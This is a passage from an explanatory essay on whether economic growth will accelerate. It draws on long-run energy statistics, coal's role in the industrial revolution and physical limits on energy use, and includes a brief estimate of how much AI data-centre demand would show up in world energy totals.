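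Timing is the main difficulty for this explanation. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet growth in income per person hardly changed. Alexander answers that a rising share of people went into research, which made up for slower population growth. This fits the 23-fold rise in research effort, but it can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100% and will probably stop rising long before that. It also means that the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years may have depended on rising research effort that happened to offset falling research productivity.

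Roodman instead argues from the lack of a simple theory of steady growth. Charles Jones has suggested that steady population growth is the underlying cause, but the US population growth rate has fallen fourfold, which counts against this. So Roodman finds it hard to rule out that steady growth is a "temporary, century-scale deviation" from acceleration.

His argument establishes less than Alexander's because he doesn't identify what would bring the acceleration back. Economists' lack of a neat theory of steady growth isn't evidence that such growth will end. Smaller families also broke the feedback he relies on. If nothing restores it, the equation predicts slower growth as population levels off, much as Korotayev and LePoire expect, though for a different reason. More researchers could overcome a slowdown caused by a shortage of them, but not one caused by a ceiling on technology.

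### Which past should we use as a guide?

Halperin says the forecast depends on whether we anchor our prior beliefs on the past 150 years of steady 2% growth or on the whole of history, in which doubling times became shorter and shorter. He doesn't choose between them.

The two starting points refer to different quantities. The 2% is growth in output per person in one leading country, while the long acceleration is in total world output, which also rose because population grew. Both patterns held in the first half of the twentieth century. If world population stops growing, as demographers expect, world output will grow only as fast as income per person.

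The long acceleration is a good guide to future growth only if something like its original cause still operates. More output no longer leads to more people, so unless something substitutes for the extra people, the past 150 years are a better guide. Even the 2% annual growth of that period may be too high a forecast, because Americans sustained it by multiplying their research effort many times over. That will be hard to repeat with human researchers alone, since the world's population is heading for a peak.

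## What do long-run energy figures show?

Energy use is a partly independent check on the slowdown in output after 1960. Statisticians measure it in physical units, so they don't have to compare the prices of goods centuries apart. The usual measure is primary energy, which is energy as taken from nature, before people convert it into electricity, motion or usable heat. Statisticians count coal, for example, by the heat it gives off when it burns, even if a power station loses more than half of that heat making electricity.

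### Counting firewood, fodder and sunlight

*An energy-based macroeconomic model validated by global historical series since 1820* (Bercegol and Benisty, 2020) uses a database that the economic historian Paolo Malanima compiled for 1820 to 2016. The database adds up eight energy sources: food for people, fodder for working animals, firewood and other plant fuels, coal, oil, natural gas, nuclear power, and electricity from water, wind, sun and the earth's heat.

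National figures for coal, oil and gas go back to 1800. Few people recorded how much wood they gathered or how much their oxen ate, so Malanima estimated average use per person for each of eight world regions and multiplied it by population. The early totals therefore rise partly because the population estimates rise. Many figures are for every fifth or tenth year, with linear interpolation between them.

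Firewood is the largest source of doubt. Researchers estimate the weight of wood people burned and convert it to energy. Malanima assumes 12.5 megajoules per kilogram, which is right for wood that is about a third water. Drier wood yields up to 17 and wetter wood as little as 9.5. Bercegol and Benisty find that this range changes the earliest world totals by about 20% either way, and later ones by less. Vaclav Smil and Victor Court give much higher figures for nineteenth-century firewood. Bercegol and Benisty reject these because they imply that the average person worldwide got more energy from plant fuels alone than the average French person got from all sources, although France was relatively rich and heated its homes mainly with wood. If the higher figures were right, energy use would have grown more slowly in the nineteenth century.

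Leaving out traditional sources (food, fodder and firewood) altogether distorts the record more. When a steam locomotive replaces horses, a series without fodder shows the added coal but not the drop in fodder. Energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output, then seems to rise through the nineteenth century and fall in the twentieth. With the traditional sources included, it stays roughly flat for the first hundred years.

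Solar and wind power raise a different problem, because they burn no fuel. Suppose solar panels replace a power station that burns 100 units of coal to make 40 units of electricity. If statisticians count only the 40 units of electricity from the panels, measured energy use falls by 60 units, which looks like a gain in efficiency even though consumers get the same electricity as before. If they instead count the 100 units of coal that the panels made unnecessary, the total doesn't change. The choice hardly affects the historical record, since fossil fuels still supplied about 85% of primary energy when Bercegol and Benisty wrote, but it matters more as solar and wind expand.

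### A peak after the Second World War

Between 1820 and 2016, world energy use rose about 40-fold and output about 90-fold. The table shows average growth in percent per year. The second column is total energy growth minus population growth, and the third is total energy growth minus output growth.

| Period | Total energy | Energy per person | Energy intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1850 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
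| 1850–1870 | 1.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| 1870–1900 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 1900–1920 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1920–1950 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| 1950–1980 | 3.7 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 1980–2016 | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1.2 |

Growth in energy use peaked in 1950–80, like growth in output and population, and then roughly halved. Slower population growth accounts for only 0.5 percentage points of the 1.8-point fall, slower growth in income per person for 0.9, and faster improvement in energy intensity for 0.4. The post-war slowdown therefore can't be just an artefact of how economists adjust output for inflation.

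Up to 1980, these figures are compatible with hyperbolic growth. The growth rate rose from 1.0% in the first period to 3.7% in 1950–80, while energy use rose about tenfold. That corresponds to a scale effect B of roughly 0.55, the same as Roodman's estimate for output. But growth in 1920–50 was well below what such a curve implies, and a single jump after the war would explain the figures about as well. The curve also implies growth of about 5% a year by 1980 and infinite energy use around 2015, whereas actual growth over those years was 1.9%.

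Energy intensity has a different history. Energy use and output both grew about fourfold between 1820 and 1920. Over the next century output grew 24-fold and energy use only 9.5-fold, so intensity fell by about 60%. Bercegol and Benisty attribute the change to technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, and they propose that efficiency improves faster the more energy the world uses:

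growth rate of output per unit of energy = 0.00046 × (energy use ÷ energy use in 1820)

With energy use at 40 times its 1820 level, this gives about 1.8% a year. If energy use kept growing by 1.9% a year, the equation implies that world output would be growing by about 11% a year in 2100. It also implies that efficiency gains rose from about 0.6% a year in 1950–80 to 1.4% in 1980–2016. They actually rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, so the equation gets the direction right, but a change between two periods is a weak basis for projecting to the end of the century. The fit also doesn't show whether energy use causes innovation or only accompanies it.

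### Why rich countries have levelled off

Energy use per person has stopped rising in some rich countries. To find out why, Bogmans, Kiyasseh and colleagues (2020), in *Energy, Efficiency Gains and Economic Development*, gathered figures for 127 countries for the International Monetary Fund, some of them going back to 1850. Their main analysis covers 97 countries from 1971 to 2017 and leaves out energy exporters and former communist economies. World energy demand grew by 150% in that time, or about 2% a year. (The paper gives "more than 3 percent", apparently by dividing 150 by the number of years without compounding.)

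The analysis relates each country's energy use to its population and income, allowing the effect of income to change as a country gets richer. In the poorest countries, energy use at first falls as incomes rise, probably because people replace firewood with more efficient fuels. The effect of income is strongest at about $10,000 per person, in 2011 dollars, where 1% more income goes with about 1% more energy. It then weakens but doesn't reach zero until income is about $107,000, far above that of any country in the analysis.

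Energy use levels off much earlier than that because technology improves. At any given income, countries needed about 1.2% less energy each year. By the study's coefficients, 1% more income raises energy use by about 0.65% in a country with an income of $43,000 per person. Income growth of 1.9% a year then adds 1.2% a year to energy use, which the efficiency gain cancels. Fifteen countries had passed this income level, including the United States, Germany, Japan and Singapore. The $43,000 figure is uncertain, and different versions of the analysis put it anywhere from $30,000 to $90,000.

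Rich countries have also moved some factories abroad, but this explains only a little of the levelling off. Bogmans and colleagues estimate that without such relocation since 1990, US energy use would have been 4.1% higher in 2017 and China's 10.7% lower.

Energy demand in these countries is flat because incomes there grow slowly, not because people have all the energy they want. If income at the $43,000 level grew by 10% a year and efficiency kept improving at the old pace, energy use would rise by about 5% a year. World income per person was only about $15,000 in 2015. At that level, the effect of income on energy demand is still close to its maximum, so Bogmans and colleagues don't expect world demand to level off soon.

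They also suggest that the easiest efficiency gains may be gone, because average gains were larger in their longer historical samples than the 1.2% since 1971. But those samples contain different countries. In the 27 countries with data from 1900, efficiency improved faster in recent decades, with gains averaging 1.9% a year after 1971 compared with 1.3% over the whole period.

### Does energy use follow the sum of all past output?

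The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett thinks economists compare energy with the wrong quantity. In his view, today's energy use depends on everything people have ever produced. Roads, buildings, customs and knowledge all take energy to sustain, much as an adult eats mainly to maintain a body that grew years ago. Garrett, Grasselli and Keen (2020), in *Past production constrains current energy demands*, write this as

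E = λ·W

where E is the rate at which the world uses primary energy, W is world output summed over all of history and adjusted for inflation, and λ is a constant. From 1980 to 2017, λ averaged 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars, in 2010 prices. It was 6.0 in the 1980s and 5.8 in each later period. Every trillion dollars' worth of goods and services, whether people produced them last year or in ancient Rome, would thus require another 5.9 gigawatts today.

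In *Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history* (2022), Garrett, Grasselli and Keen extend the comparison to 1970–2019. Over those fifty years, energy use grew 2.8-fold and cumulative output 2.7-fold, while yearly output grew 4.5-fold. They conclude that falling energy intensity is not evidence that the economy is becoming less dependent on energy.

In any year, W rises by that year's output, Y. The equation therefore also implies

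Y = (1/λ)·dE/dt

so output depends on how fast energy use is increasing. At recent levels of output, energy use should rise by about 480 gigawatts a year, or 2.4%. The measured rise between 2010 and 2017 was 1.6% a year, or 320 gigawatts. The match had been much closer from 1980 to 2010, when energy use grew by 2.0% a year and the equation implied 2.1%. Garrett and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the later gap, but they point to the short period and possible errors in measuring inflation. They add that a sustained fall in λ would be evidence that output was separating from energy use.

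The second equation implies that if energy use stopped growing, real output would be zero, however much people went on making and selling. The 2022 paper accepts this and suggests that the lost value would appear in the accounts as hyperinflation. Two years earlier, the same three researchers wrote that real output could stay positive in such an economy, with all of it going to consumption and upkeep.

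### The forecast from the 1950s

Garrett also tested his theory by asking what someone could have predicted in 1960. Garrett (2015), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, starts with the growth rate of cumulative output, η. If λ is constant, this is also the growth rate of energy use. He argues that technical progress raises η but that a larger civilization finds it harder to keep up the same rate of growth:

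growth rate of η = technical progress − 2η

In the 1950s, η averaged 0.9% a year and was growing by 3.3% a year. Technical progress must therefore have been 5.1% a year (3.3 + 2 × 0.9). If technical progress stays at that rate, η rises along an S-curve and levels off at half the rate, about 2.55%.

| Growth per year, 2000–2010 | Hindcast | Actual | 1950s rate unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
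| World output | 2.8% | 2.6% | 4.0% |

Garrett scores such a hindcast by how much it reduces the error compared with assuming that nothing changes. The model scores 96% for energy and 91% for output. The output score is a good result because the model predicted the slowdown using only data from before it began.

The energy result is much weaker, because its 1.0% starting rate was calculated from Garrett's equation, not measured. In the data that Bercegol and Benisty use, energy use grew by 3.7% a year between 1950 and 1980. Garrett's equation implies growth of about 1.0% a year for the first twenty of those years. For both to be right, energy use would have to have grown by about 9% a year throughout the 1970s. The model's final growth rate of 2.3% is close to the actual rate of about 2.4%, but the model shows growth rising from 1.0% when it actually fell from a much higher rate.

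Technical progress was not constant either. Garrett estimated it separately, from fuel discoveries and the energy needed to obtain raw materials, at about 7% a year for 1950–70 and about 1% a year for the next two decades. He suggests that the effects of the early burst took decades to spread, in which case assuming a constant rate would work well enough.

Hanley (2025), in *Critique of 'Lotka's wheel and the long arm of history'*, found the same weakness by rebuilding the series back to the year 1. In the rebuilt series, energy use before 1970 is much lower than in Garrett's figures and output is somewhat higher. The ratio of energy use to cumulative output therefore isn't constant before 1970, and its trend changes sharply around that year. Hanley still considers the relation probable from 1970 onwards. The astronomer Richard Nolthenius reports that he checked it independently and also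 found a nearly constant ratio for that period.

Garrett objected that Hanley hadn't justified the choice of data and should have converted currencies at market exchange rates instead of by purchasing power. Blair Fix, who reviewed Hanley's paper, agreed that the data needed more explanation. But he pointed out that the older output figures in Garrett's series also use purchasing power, so the series switches method partway through. Fix expects the ratio to depend heavily on the choice of dataset.

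### A constant ratio without a law

Garrett's first paper on the relation appeared in the journal *Climatic Change* in 2011, alongside two critical commentaries. One advised forecasters to "err on the side of humility and uncertainty". In *Criticisms from Climatic Change* (2014), Garrett replies that both commentaries misread his paper in a way "akin to confusing speed with acceleration", and that the journal refused to publish his response. A referee of the 2022 paper objected that curves alone couldn't justify the equation. In *Response to Reviewer 1*, Garrett and his co-authors answer that the equation for output follows mathematically if the ratio is constant, and that physical reasoning supports the ratio.

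Two smooth, rising series can keep a nearly constant ratio without any law connecting them, because the ratio changes only by the difference between their growth rates. From 1980 to 2010, cumulative output grew by 2.06% a year and energy use by 1.98%, so the ratio changed by about 2% in thirty years. Cumulative output is bound to be smooth because it is a sum over all of history, which no single year changes much. The close match is therefore little more than one coincidence, that both series grew by about 2% a year, rather than dozens of independent yearly confirmations.

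Garrett denies that he relies on correlation. He compares λ to Planck's constant, which links the energy of a photon to its frequency, and argues that an unchanging ratio is a much stronger finding than two series rising together. Data in the 2022 paper give this argument some support. A straight line fitted to energy and cumulative output passes almost through zero, while the line for energy and yearly output misses it by a wide margin. But energy use went through only one and a half doublings in those fifty years, and other formulas fit the data just as closely.

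*The energy representation of world GDP* (Dolgonosov, 2020) gives a formula in which yearly output depends on current energy use multiplied by all past energy use, raised to the power 0.63. It matches world output from 1965 to 2018 with a typical error of 1.2%. The formulas give different results if energy use stops growing. Real output is zero in Garrett's, while output at first still grows by about 1.4% a year in Dolgonosov's and about 1.8% in Bercegol and Benisty's. Energy use grew throughout the period, so the good fits don't show which formula is right.

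The data also can't show how much the distant past matters. Garrett and colleagues start their sum with $250 trillion for everything people had produced by the year 1. Doubling that amount lowers λ from 5.9 to 5.2 but leaves it almost as steady. The result is therefore less sensitive to errors in ancient data, but a near-constant ratio is also compatible with very different histories. On Roodman's assumptions about prehistoric population and income, foragers before 10,000 BCE produced about $350 trillion in 1990 dollars, more than Garrett and colleagues' total for all production up to the year 1.

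Andrew Jarvis, commenting on Hanley's paper, objects that the sum still counts in full what people made long ago, although most of it has decayed. Garrett answers that the adjustment for inflation takes account of decay. But that adjustment corrects for price changes and doesn't subtract the value of a house that has since fallen down.

### When would AI show up in the world total?

These series end between 2016 and 2019, before companies began building data centres for AI on today's scale, so they can't show any effect of AI. But they can be used to estimate how much more electricity data centres would have to use to raise world energy use by 1%. World energy use in 2019 was 609 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules), an average of 19.3 terawatts, so a 1% increase would take 193 gigawatts of primary power. If the extra energy came from power stations that turn 40% of their fuel into electricity,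 data centres would have to draw another 77 gigawatts continuously.

AI would have to add about 140 gigawatts of electricity demand every year to bring growth in energy use from its 1980–2016 rate of 1.9% a year back to the post-war 3.7%. If solar panels supplied the power and statisticians counted only the electricity, AI would have to add two and a half times as much. A sector that uses 0.5% of the world's primary energy and grows by 20% a year adds only 0.1 percentage points to growth in world energy use, which is no more than the rounding in the long-run figures.

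Explosive growth of the whole economy would be much easier to see. If output grew by 30% a year and energy intensity kept falling by 1.2% a year, world energy use would double in under three years. Such growth would show up in the energy statistics unless energy intensity fell many times faster than it has at any time in the past two centuries.

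## How much of past growth came from fossil fuels, and can it be repeated?

Until a few centuries ago, people got nearly all their energy from plants that had grown recently. Coal, oil and gas contain energy that living things stored over hundreds of millions of years. If this store caused the acceleration in growth, the acceleration was a one-time gain, because it depended on people using the store faster each year, and there is a limit to how fast they can use it. Extrapolating the curve to a singularity would then wrongly assume that a finite store could keep making growth accelerate.

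This argument needs evidence that fossil fuels caused much of past growth, and a reason to think that no other energy source or input could have the same effect.

### Coal in place of woodland

The historian Tony Wrigley made the best-known case for coal's role in growth. His article *Opening Pandora's box*, on the economics site VoxEU, begins with Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who wrongly thought economic growth had to end because people could increase labour and capital but not land. Land supplied food, wool, timber, fodder for working animals and the firewood used to smelt metal. Photosynthesis captures less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, so a country's area tightly limited its energy supply. Coal lifted this limit for heat, and the steam engine later turned that heat into motion.

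Wrigley calculated that English coal in 1800 yielded as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland, a third of the country's area. *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) cites this figure and another historian's estimate that by the 1820s British coal was replacing woodland the size of the whole island. Without coal, a shortage of woodland would also have limited iron production. According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the industrial revolution*, charcoal from woodland covering half of Britain could have supported at most 1.25 million tonnes of iron a year. British ironmakers produced 2.5 million tonnes in 1850.

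Wrigley considers coal necessary but not sufficient for the industrial revolution. He focuses less on why growth began than on why it continued when Smith and Ricardo had expected it to stop.

Robert Allen also argues that cheap coal, combined with high wages, helped growth begin. In an article for VoxEU, he describes how London grew from 50,000 people in 1500 to half a million in 1700 and outgrew its supply of wood. By the end of the sixteenth century, firewood and charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same energy. People rebuilt their houses with narrow fireplaces and chimneys to burn coal, and mines near Newcastle came to supply the cheapest energy in the world.

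Allen's evidence is that other countries had access to the same inventions but made little use of them. By the late 1780s, England had more than 20,000 spinning jennies, the first successful machines for spinning cotton, while France had 900, even though its government had promoted them. But workers turned the jenny by hand, so this is evidence about wages rather than coal. An ironworks in Burgundy is better evidence about coal. It had enough capital, suitable raw materials and experienced English engineers, but it failed because coal there cost too much.

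British engineers then cut the coal a steam engine burned to deliver one horsepower for an hour from 45 pounds in the early eighteenth century to 2 pounds in the mid-nineteenth. Engines that had made sense only beside a mine became profitable in countries where fuel was expensive. On Allen's account, cheap coal made the technology worth developing, but the mature technology needed far less coal.

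### How much growth can energy account for?

Fernihough and O'Rourke tested coal's effect on 2,147 European cities between 1300 and 1900. They used population because no one has output figures for so many cities. They compared the growth of cities near and far from coalfields, before and after coke-fired ironmaking and steam engines spread. They controlled for lasting differences between cities, the general growth of European towns, and changes within each country, as well as distance to the Atlantic, rough terrain, and how well potatoes and grain grew nearby.

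Fernihough and O'Rourke estimate that coal explains around 60% of the growth in European city populations from 1750 to 1900. People might have looked hardest for coal near cities that were already thriving, so the estimate uses distance to rocks from the Carboniferous period to predict distance to coalfields. These rocks often contain coal and are much older than the cities. The final version of the paper, Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021), reports no relationship between coalfields and city growth before 1750 and a substantial one afterwards.

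This is strong evidence that coal shaped where industry grew, but weaker evidence about total growth, because the method compares the growth of cities near coal with that of cities farther away. If a factory moves from a distant city to a coalfield, the comparison counts both the coalfield's gain and the distant city's loss as effects of coal. The 60% figure could therefore include activity that would have taken place anyway.

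To estimate the effect on a whole economy, Stern and Kander (2011), in *The Role of Energy in the Industrial Revolution and Modern Economic Growth*, built a model of Sweden from 1800 to 2000. Output in the model depends on energy and on a combination of capital and labour, and energy is hard to replace. Innovation can make either of them more productive. They then removed one source of growth at a time:

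| What stays at its 1800 level or stops | Swedish income per person in 2000, as a share of the model's baseline |
|---|---|
| Amount of energy | 42% |
| Quality of energy (for example, the shift to electricity) | 79% |
| Innovation in using energy | 24% |
| Innovation that makes labour more productive | 28% |

Without more energy, growth would have been about half a percentage point slower each year. With no improvement in the amount, quality or use of energy, income would have ended at a third of its 1800 level. Stern and Kander don't think either history is realistic, because saving, population and invention would have responded to a shortage. In the version of their model that fits best, labour becomes less productive between 1850 and 1900, which they find hard to explain.

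Their result also isn't specific to fossil fuels. Their measure of energy includes food, fodder and firewood, and better stoves count as innovation in using energy. *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden* separates traditional sources from modern ones, and attributes more than a third of Swedish growth between 1850 and 1950 to energy and energy-related innovation. But Sweden's growth sped up while much of its economy still relied on wood and muscle power, and from 1850 to 1890, innovation in using traditional sources contributed more than innovation in using modern ones.

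*Accounting for Growth* (Ayres and Warr, 2002) attributes a larger role to energy. Economists usually find that capital and labour explain only part of growth, and they attribute the rest to technical progress. Ayres and Warr replaced that unexplained part with "useful work", the motion, heat and electricity that people get from energy after conversion losses. They calculated it by multiplying each use of energy in the United States by its estimated efficiency in each year. For example, the fuel needed to generate a unit of electricity fell by a factor of nine over the twentieth century.

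When they put raw energy into their equation alongside capital and labour, it fitted US output since 1900 poorly. When they used useful work instead, the equation followed actual growth closely until the mid-1970s and left only about 12% of later growth unexplained. *Useful work and information as drivers of economic growth* (Warr and Ayres, 2012) again reports that useful work accounts for US growth up to 1973–74.

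The contrast between the two fits weakens the case that fuel itself drove growth. Useful work rose faster than fuel use because engines, furnaces and power stations improved, which is itself technical progress. Useful work could therefore track the progress of technology in general, even if energy contributed little to it. Ayres and Warr acknowledge that a close correlation can't show which caused which.

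### The case that coal mattered little

In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, Gregory Clark and David Jacks asked what Britain would have lost without its coal. They first supposed that the coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands instead. English landowners would have lost their coal rents, at most about 0.2% of national income. Bringing all of England's coal in by sea would have cost another 3.9% of GDP.

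They then supposed that Europe had no usable coal. English homes burned about 22 million tons in the 1860s. Growing enough firewood to replace it would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all of England's farmland, but ships could have brought wood from the Baltic. Household fuel would have cost about twice as much, a loss of up to 2% of GDP. If industry had used as much energy as it did with coal, its extra fuel costs would have been at least another 4% of GDP. Fernihough and O'Rourke cite the published version for a total loss of no more than 4%. Even a 6% loss would have equaled only about six years of growth at 1% a year.

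The calculation is most persuasive for the early decades. Homes used only about 35% of the coal, so replacing all of it with wood at the same yield per acre would have taken about 70 million acres, more than twice the area of England. Clark and Jacks accept that such demand would probably have raised the price of Baltic wood. Their figures end in 1869, before most of the growth in world energy use. They show that Britain could have industrialized for a while without coal, but not that the world could have increased its energy use 40-fold by burning wood.

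Clark and Jacks also looked for a breakthrough in mining, but productivity there rose by only about 0.1% a year between the 1760s and the 1860s, compared with 3.1% in cotton textiles. If miners in the 1740s had expected deeper coal to cost much more, owners of shallow seams would have held out for high rents. In a simulation with steeply rising costs, rents came to 42% of the price at the mine, while actual rents were around 10%. Owners apparently expected to find plenty more coal at a similar cost, which suggests that people could have expanded mining much earlier if they had wanted the coal.

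The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that growth came mainly from advances in knowledge. Without coal, he argues, inventors would have worked on replacing it with water power, peat, wood or more efficient machines. In his view, scarcity influences what people invent but isn't what starts them inventing. Coal cost two to two and a half times as much in Ireland as in Britain, but outside metalworking, fuel was at most 4% of an Irish producer's costs. By Mokyr's estimate, expensive coal raised total costs by 10% at most, and low Irish wages should have more than made up for it. Ireland's failure to industrialize must therefore have had other causes.

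Stern and Kander also cite Madsen and colleagues, who found that changes in British coal production between 1700 and 1915 had no significant effect on labour productivity growth once they allowed for innovation. Stern and Kander reply that the test detects only short-run effects, and that people needed innovation to use more coal. Coal and knowledge were each less useful without the other, so it is hard to separate their contributions to growth.

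### When a small cost share misleads

Mokyr's calculation, like much of Clark and Jacks's, multiplies a change in the price of fuel by fuel's small share of costs. Standard theory supports this for small changes. If energy is 5% of costs and its price equals the value of the extra output it produces, losing 1% of the energy lowers output by about 0.05%. For a large loss, the fall in output depends on how easily other inputs can replace energy.

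Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is 0.65, a 1% rise in the price of energy relative to other inputs leads firms to use 0.65% less energy relative to those inputs. Stern and Kander estimate it at between 0.64 and 0.69. Here is a simplified version of their equation with an elasticity of 0.65 and an energy share of 5%:

output = [0.95·V^(−0.54) + 0.05·E^(−0.54)]^(−1.86)

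V is capital and labour combined, E is energy, and both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. If energy falls to 0.1, the term E^(−0.54) rises to about 3.46. The bracket becomes 0.95 + 0.17, or 1.12, and output drops to 0.81. A 90% cut in energy thus lowers output by 19%, about four times what the cost share alone suggests. The loss grows quickly when substitution is harder:

| Cut in energy | Loss of output from cost share alone | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.65 | Elasticity of 0.2 |
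|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 13% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 11% | 19% | 79% |
| 99% | 5.0% | 21% | 56% | 98% |

A low elasticity also makes energy's share of costs depend on how plentiful energy is. The share rises from 5% to 15% after the 90% cut, and it falls when energy becomes abundant, as happened in Sweden. Stern and Kander estimate that the value of energy there, including food and firewood, fell from about 90% of GDP in 1800 to just over 10% in 2000. Today's small share may therefore result from two centuries of growth in energy supply, and it doesn't show that this growth was unimportant.

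In the same equation, the energy term vanishes if energy becomes unlimited and free while capital and labour stay the same. With energy at 5% of costs, output would then rise to 0.95^(−1.86), or about 1.10 times its current level. If energy is instead half of all costs, as it roughly was in Sweden in 1800, unlimited energy multiplies output by 3.6. In this model, abundant energy therefore raises output far more in a poor economy that is short of energy than in a rich one that already has plenty. The equation leaves out any new products that a new energy source could make possible.

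### Did the acceleration wait for coal?

If coal caused the acceleration, growth should have sped up once people were burning a lot of it. England is the best place to check. This table uses Wrigley's estimates for England and Wales:

| Decade | Coal as a share of all energy | Growth in coal use per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 11% | – |
| 1600s | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1650s | 33% | 2.0% |
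| 1700s | 50% | 1.5% |
| 1750s | 61% | 1.0% |
| 1800s | 79% | 2.2% |
| 1850s | 92% | 2.9% |

(The decades from the 1600s on are the first ten years of each century or half-century, such as 1700–09.)

Coal use grew by almost 2% a year for about a century and a half before 1700, and by then coal supplied half of all energy. Yet Clark finds that English productivity barely grew until the industrial revolution. Burning more coal for heat was evidently not enough to speed up growth.

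The use of coal for ironmaking and engines fits the timing better, though steam came late. Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* cites an estimate that steam engines used only a tenth of English coal by 1800. Fernihough and O'Rourke quote figures showing that steam provided 21% of the mechanical power installed in Britain in 1800, 47% in 1830 and 90% in 1870. Water supplied most of the power in the early factories. Steam could hardly have started the industrial revolution, but it supplied nearly all of the more than sixfold increase in total horsepower between 1830 and 1870.

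World economic growth also began to speed up before coal could have had much effect. In Roodman's series, average growth from 1500 to 1820 was already seven times as fast as between 10,000 BCE and 1500. England's coal in the first decade of the nineteenth century was equivalent to only about 3% of world energy use in 1820. Growth then rose about another sixteenfold to its peak of 4.9% a year in 1950–73. The growth rate therefore doubled nearly three times before fossil fuels mattered to the world economy and four times afterwards, though the later doublings account for almost all of the increase in percentage points.

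A theory based only on fossil fuels therefore can't explain why growth first sped up. Kremer's feedback between population and ideas can, although the early figures are too poor to confirm it. Fossil fuels could still explain why growth later reached several percent a year instead of running into the limit on land that Smith and Ricardo expected.

The end of the acceleration fits the energy explanation more closely. Garrett's estimate of technical progress, which draws partly on fuel discoveries, falls steeply after 1970, and world energy use grew fastest between 1950 and 1980. Ayres (2006) adds in *Turning point* that the largest efficiency gains in power stations and engines came before 1970. Output growth peaked in the same period.

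Population growth also peaked during the post-war energy boom, while Europe and Japan were rebuilding and adopting American methods. Any of these could have raised and then lowered world growth. If cheap oil had been the main cause, it should also have raised growth in the most advanced economies, but the US rate of about 2% a year hardly changed through the rise of oil and the oil shocks of the 1970s. The energy boom seems to have done more to help other countries catch up than to speed up innovation permanently.

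### What could power another acceleration?

Ayres thinks past growth can't be repeated. He lists other gains that rich countries have already made, such as specialized jobs, larger markets and the movement of unpaid household work into the paid economy. In 2006 he wrote that US growth was "almost certainly decelerating and could soon cease altogether", because efficiency was improving more slowly and oil was getting harder to find. The US economy has kept growing in the two decades since, so he was wrong at least about the timing.

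*Fueling Growth when Oil Peaks* (André and Smulders, 2012) presents a slower version of this argument. In its model, a fixed stock of oil at first gets cheaper to extract, so people use more of it and spend a smaller share of income on it. Later, scarcity outweighs the falling cost of extraction. Oil use peaks, the share of income spent on it climbs above where it began, and growth slows, though companies partly make up for this by inventing ways to save energy. The model deliberately leaves out energy sources that could replace oil, so it shows what depletion would do if nobody found one.

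Fossil fuels could support the start of explosive growth but not sustain it for long, because rapidly growing use soon exhausts a fixed stock. Suppose the remaining fossil fuel would last 100 years at today's rate of use. If use grew by 2.3% a year, it would last 52 years, and at 30% a year it would last 13. With ten times as much fuel, these figures would rise to 139 and 21 years.

Sunlight is a flow, so using it today doesn't reduce what is available tomorrow. Land once limited how much energy people could get, and solar panels loosen that limit more than coal did. A typical panel turns about 20% of the sunlight that reaches it into electricity, at least 40 times the fraction that plants capture. If sunlight on land averages about 180 watts per square metre over the year, panels covering 1% of the world's land would produce 54 terawatts, compared with the 20 or so terawatts that people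 now use from all energy sources.

So the escape from land that Wrigley describes could happen again without coal. But fast growth would use up even this supply within decades:

| Energy supply | Terawatts | Years to reach it at 2.3% growth | Years to reach it at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panels on 1% of land | 54 | 44 | 4 |
| Panels on all land | 5,400 | 246 | 21 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 399 | 35 |

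The last row is calculated from the ratio of sunlight reaching Earth to current energy use, which is 8,700. Energy use growing at 2.3% a year would increase by that factor in ln(8,700)/ln(1.023), or about 400 years. At 30% a year, it would take ln(8,700)/ln(1.3), or about 35 years. The physicist Tom Murphy, who made this calculation well known, chose 2.3% because energy use growing at that rate increases roughly tenfold each century.

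Nuclear fusion, or panels in space that beam power down, could supply more energy than sunlight on the ground. Heat would then become the limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and radiates the same amount to space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to shed 1% more, Earth must be about 0.25% warmer, or 0.7°C. Energy use would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, about 1,200 terawatts, after 180 years of growth at 2.3% or 16 years at 30%. If people released as much heat as all the sunlight reaching Earth, the surface would be some 70°C hotter. This warming would add to any caused by carbon dioxide. Ordinary solar panels mostly avoid the problem, since the sunlight they use would have warmed the ground anyway.

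### Can output keep growing if energy use can't?

The usual reply is that these limits on energy need not limit output, because people can produce more value from each unit of energy, as the long fall in energy intensity shows. A better medicine or computer program needn't take more energy than a worse one. If efficiency and quality improved fast enough, output could grow for a long time while energy use stayed level.

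Murphy replies that this would eventually make energy absurdly cheap relative to income. Suppose people spend 5% of their income on energy, and energy use and prices stay at today's levels. If output grows by 2.3% a year, that share falls to about 0.5% after a century and 0.05% after two. At 30% growth, the first tenfold fall takes only nine years. Eventually one rich person could buy the world's whole energy supply, though everyone would still need energy to eat, keep warm and run machines. Murphy thinks people would bid up the price long before then. Energy's share of spending would then stop falling, and output could no longer outgrow a fixed energy supply.

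The low-substitution equation gives his argument some support. Energy's share fell in Sweden while the energy supply was expanding, but the equation predicts that the share will rise if the supply stays fixed and everything else grows. Output also has a limit in that case, because with energy fixed at 1, the term for capital and labour shrinks towards zero as they grow. The limit is 0.05^(−1.86), or about 260 times the current level of output.

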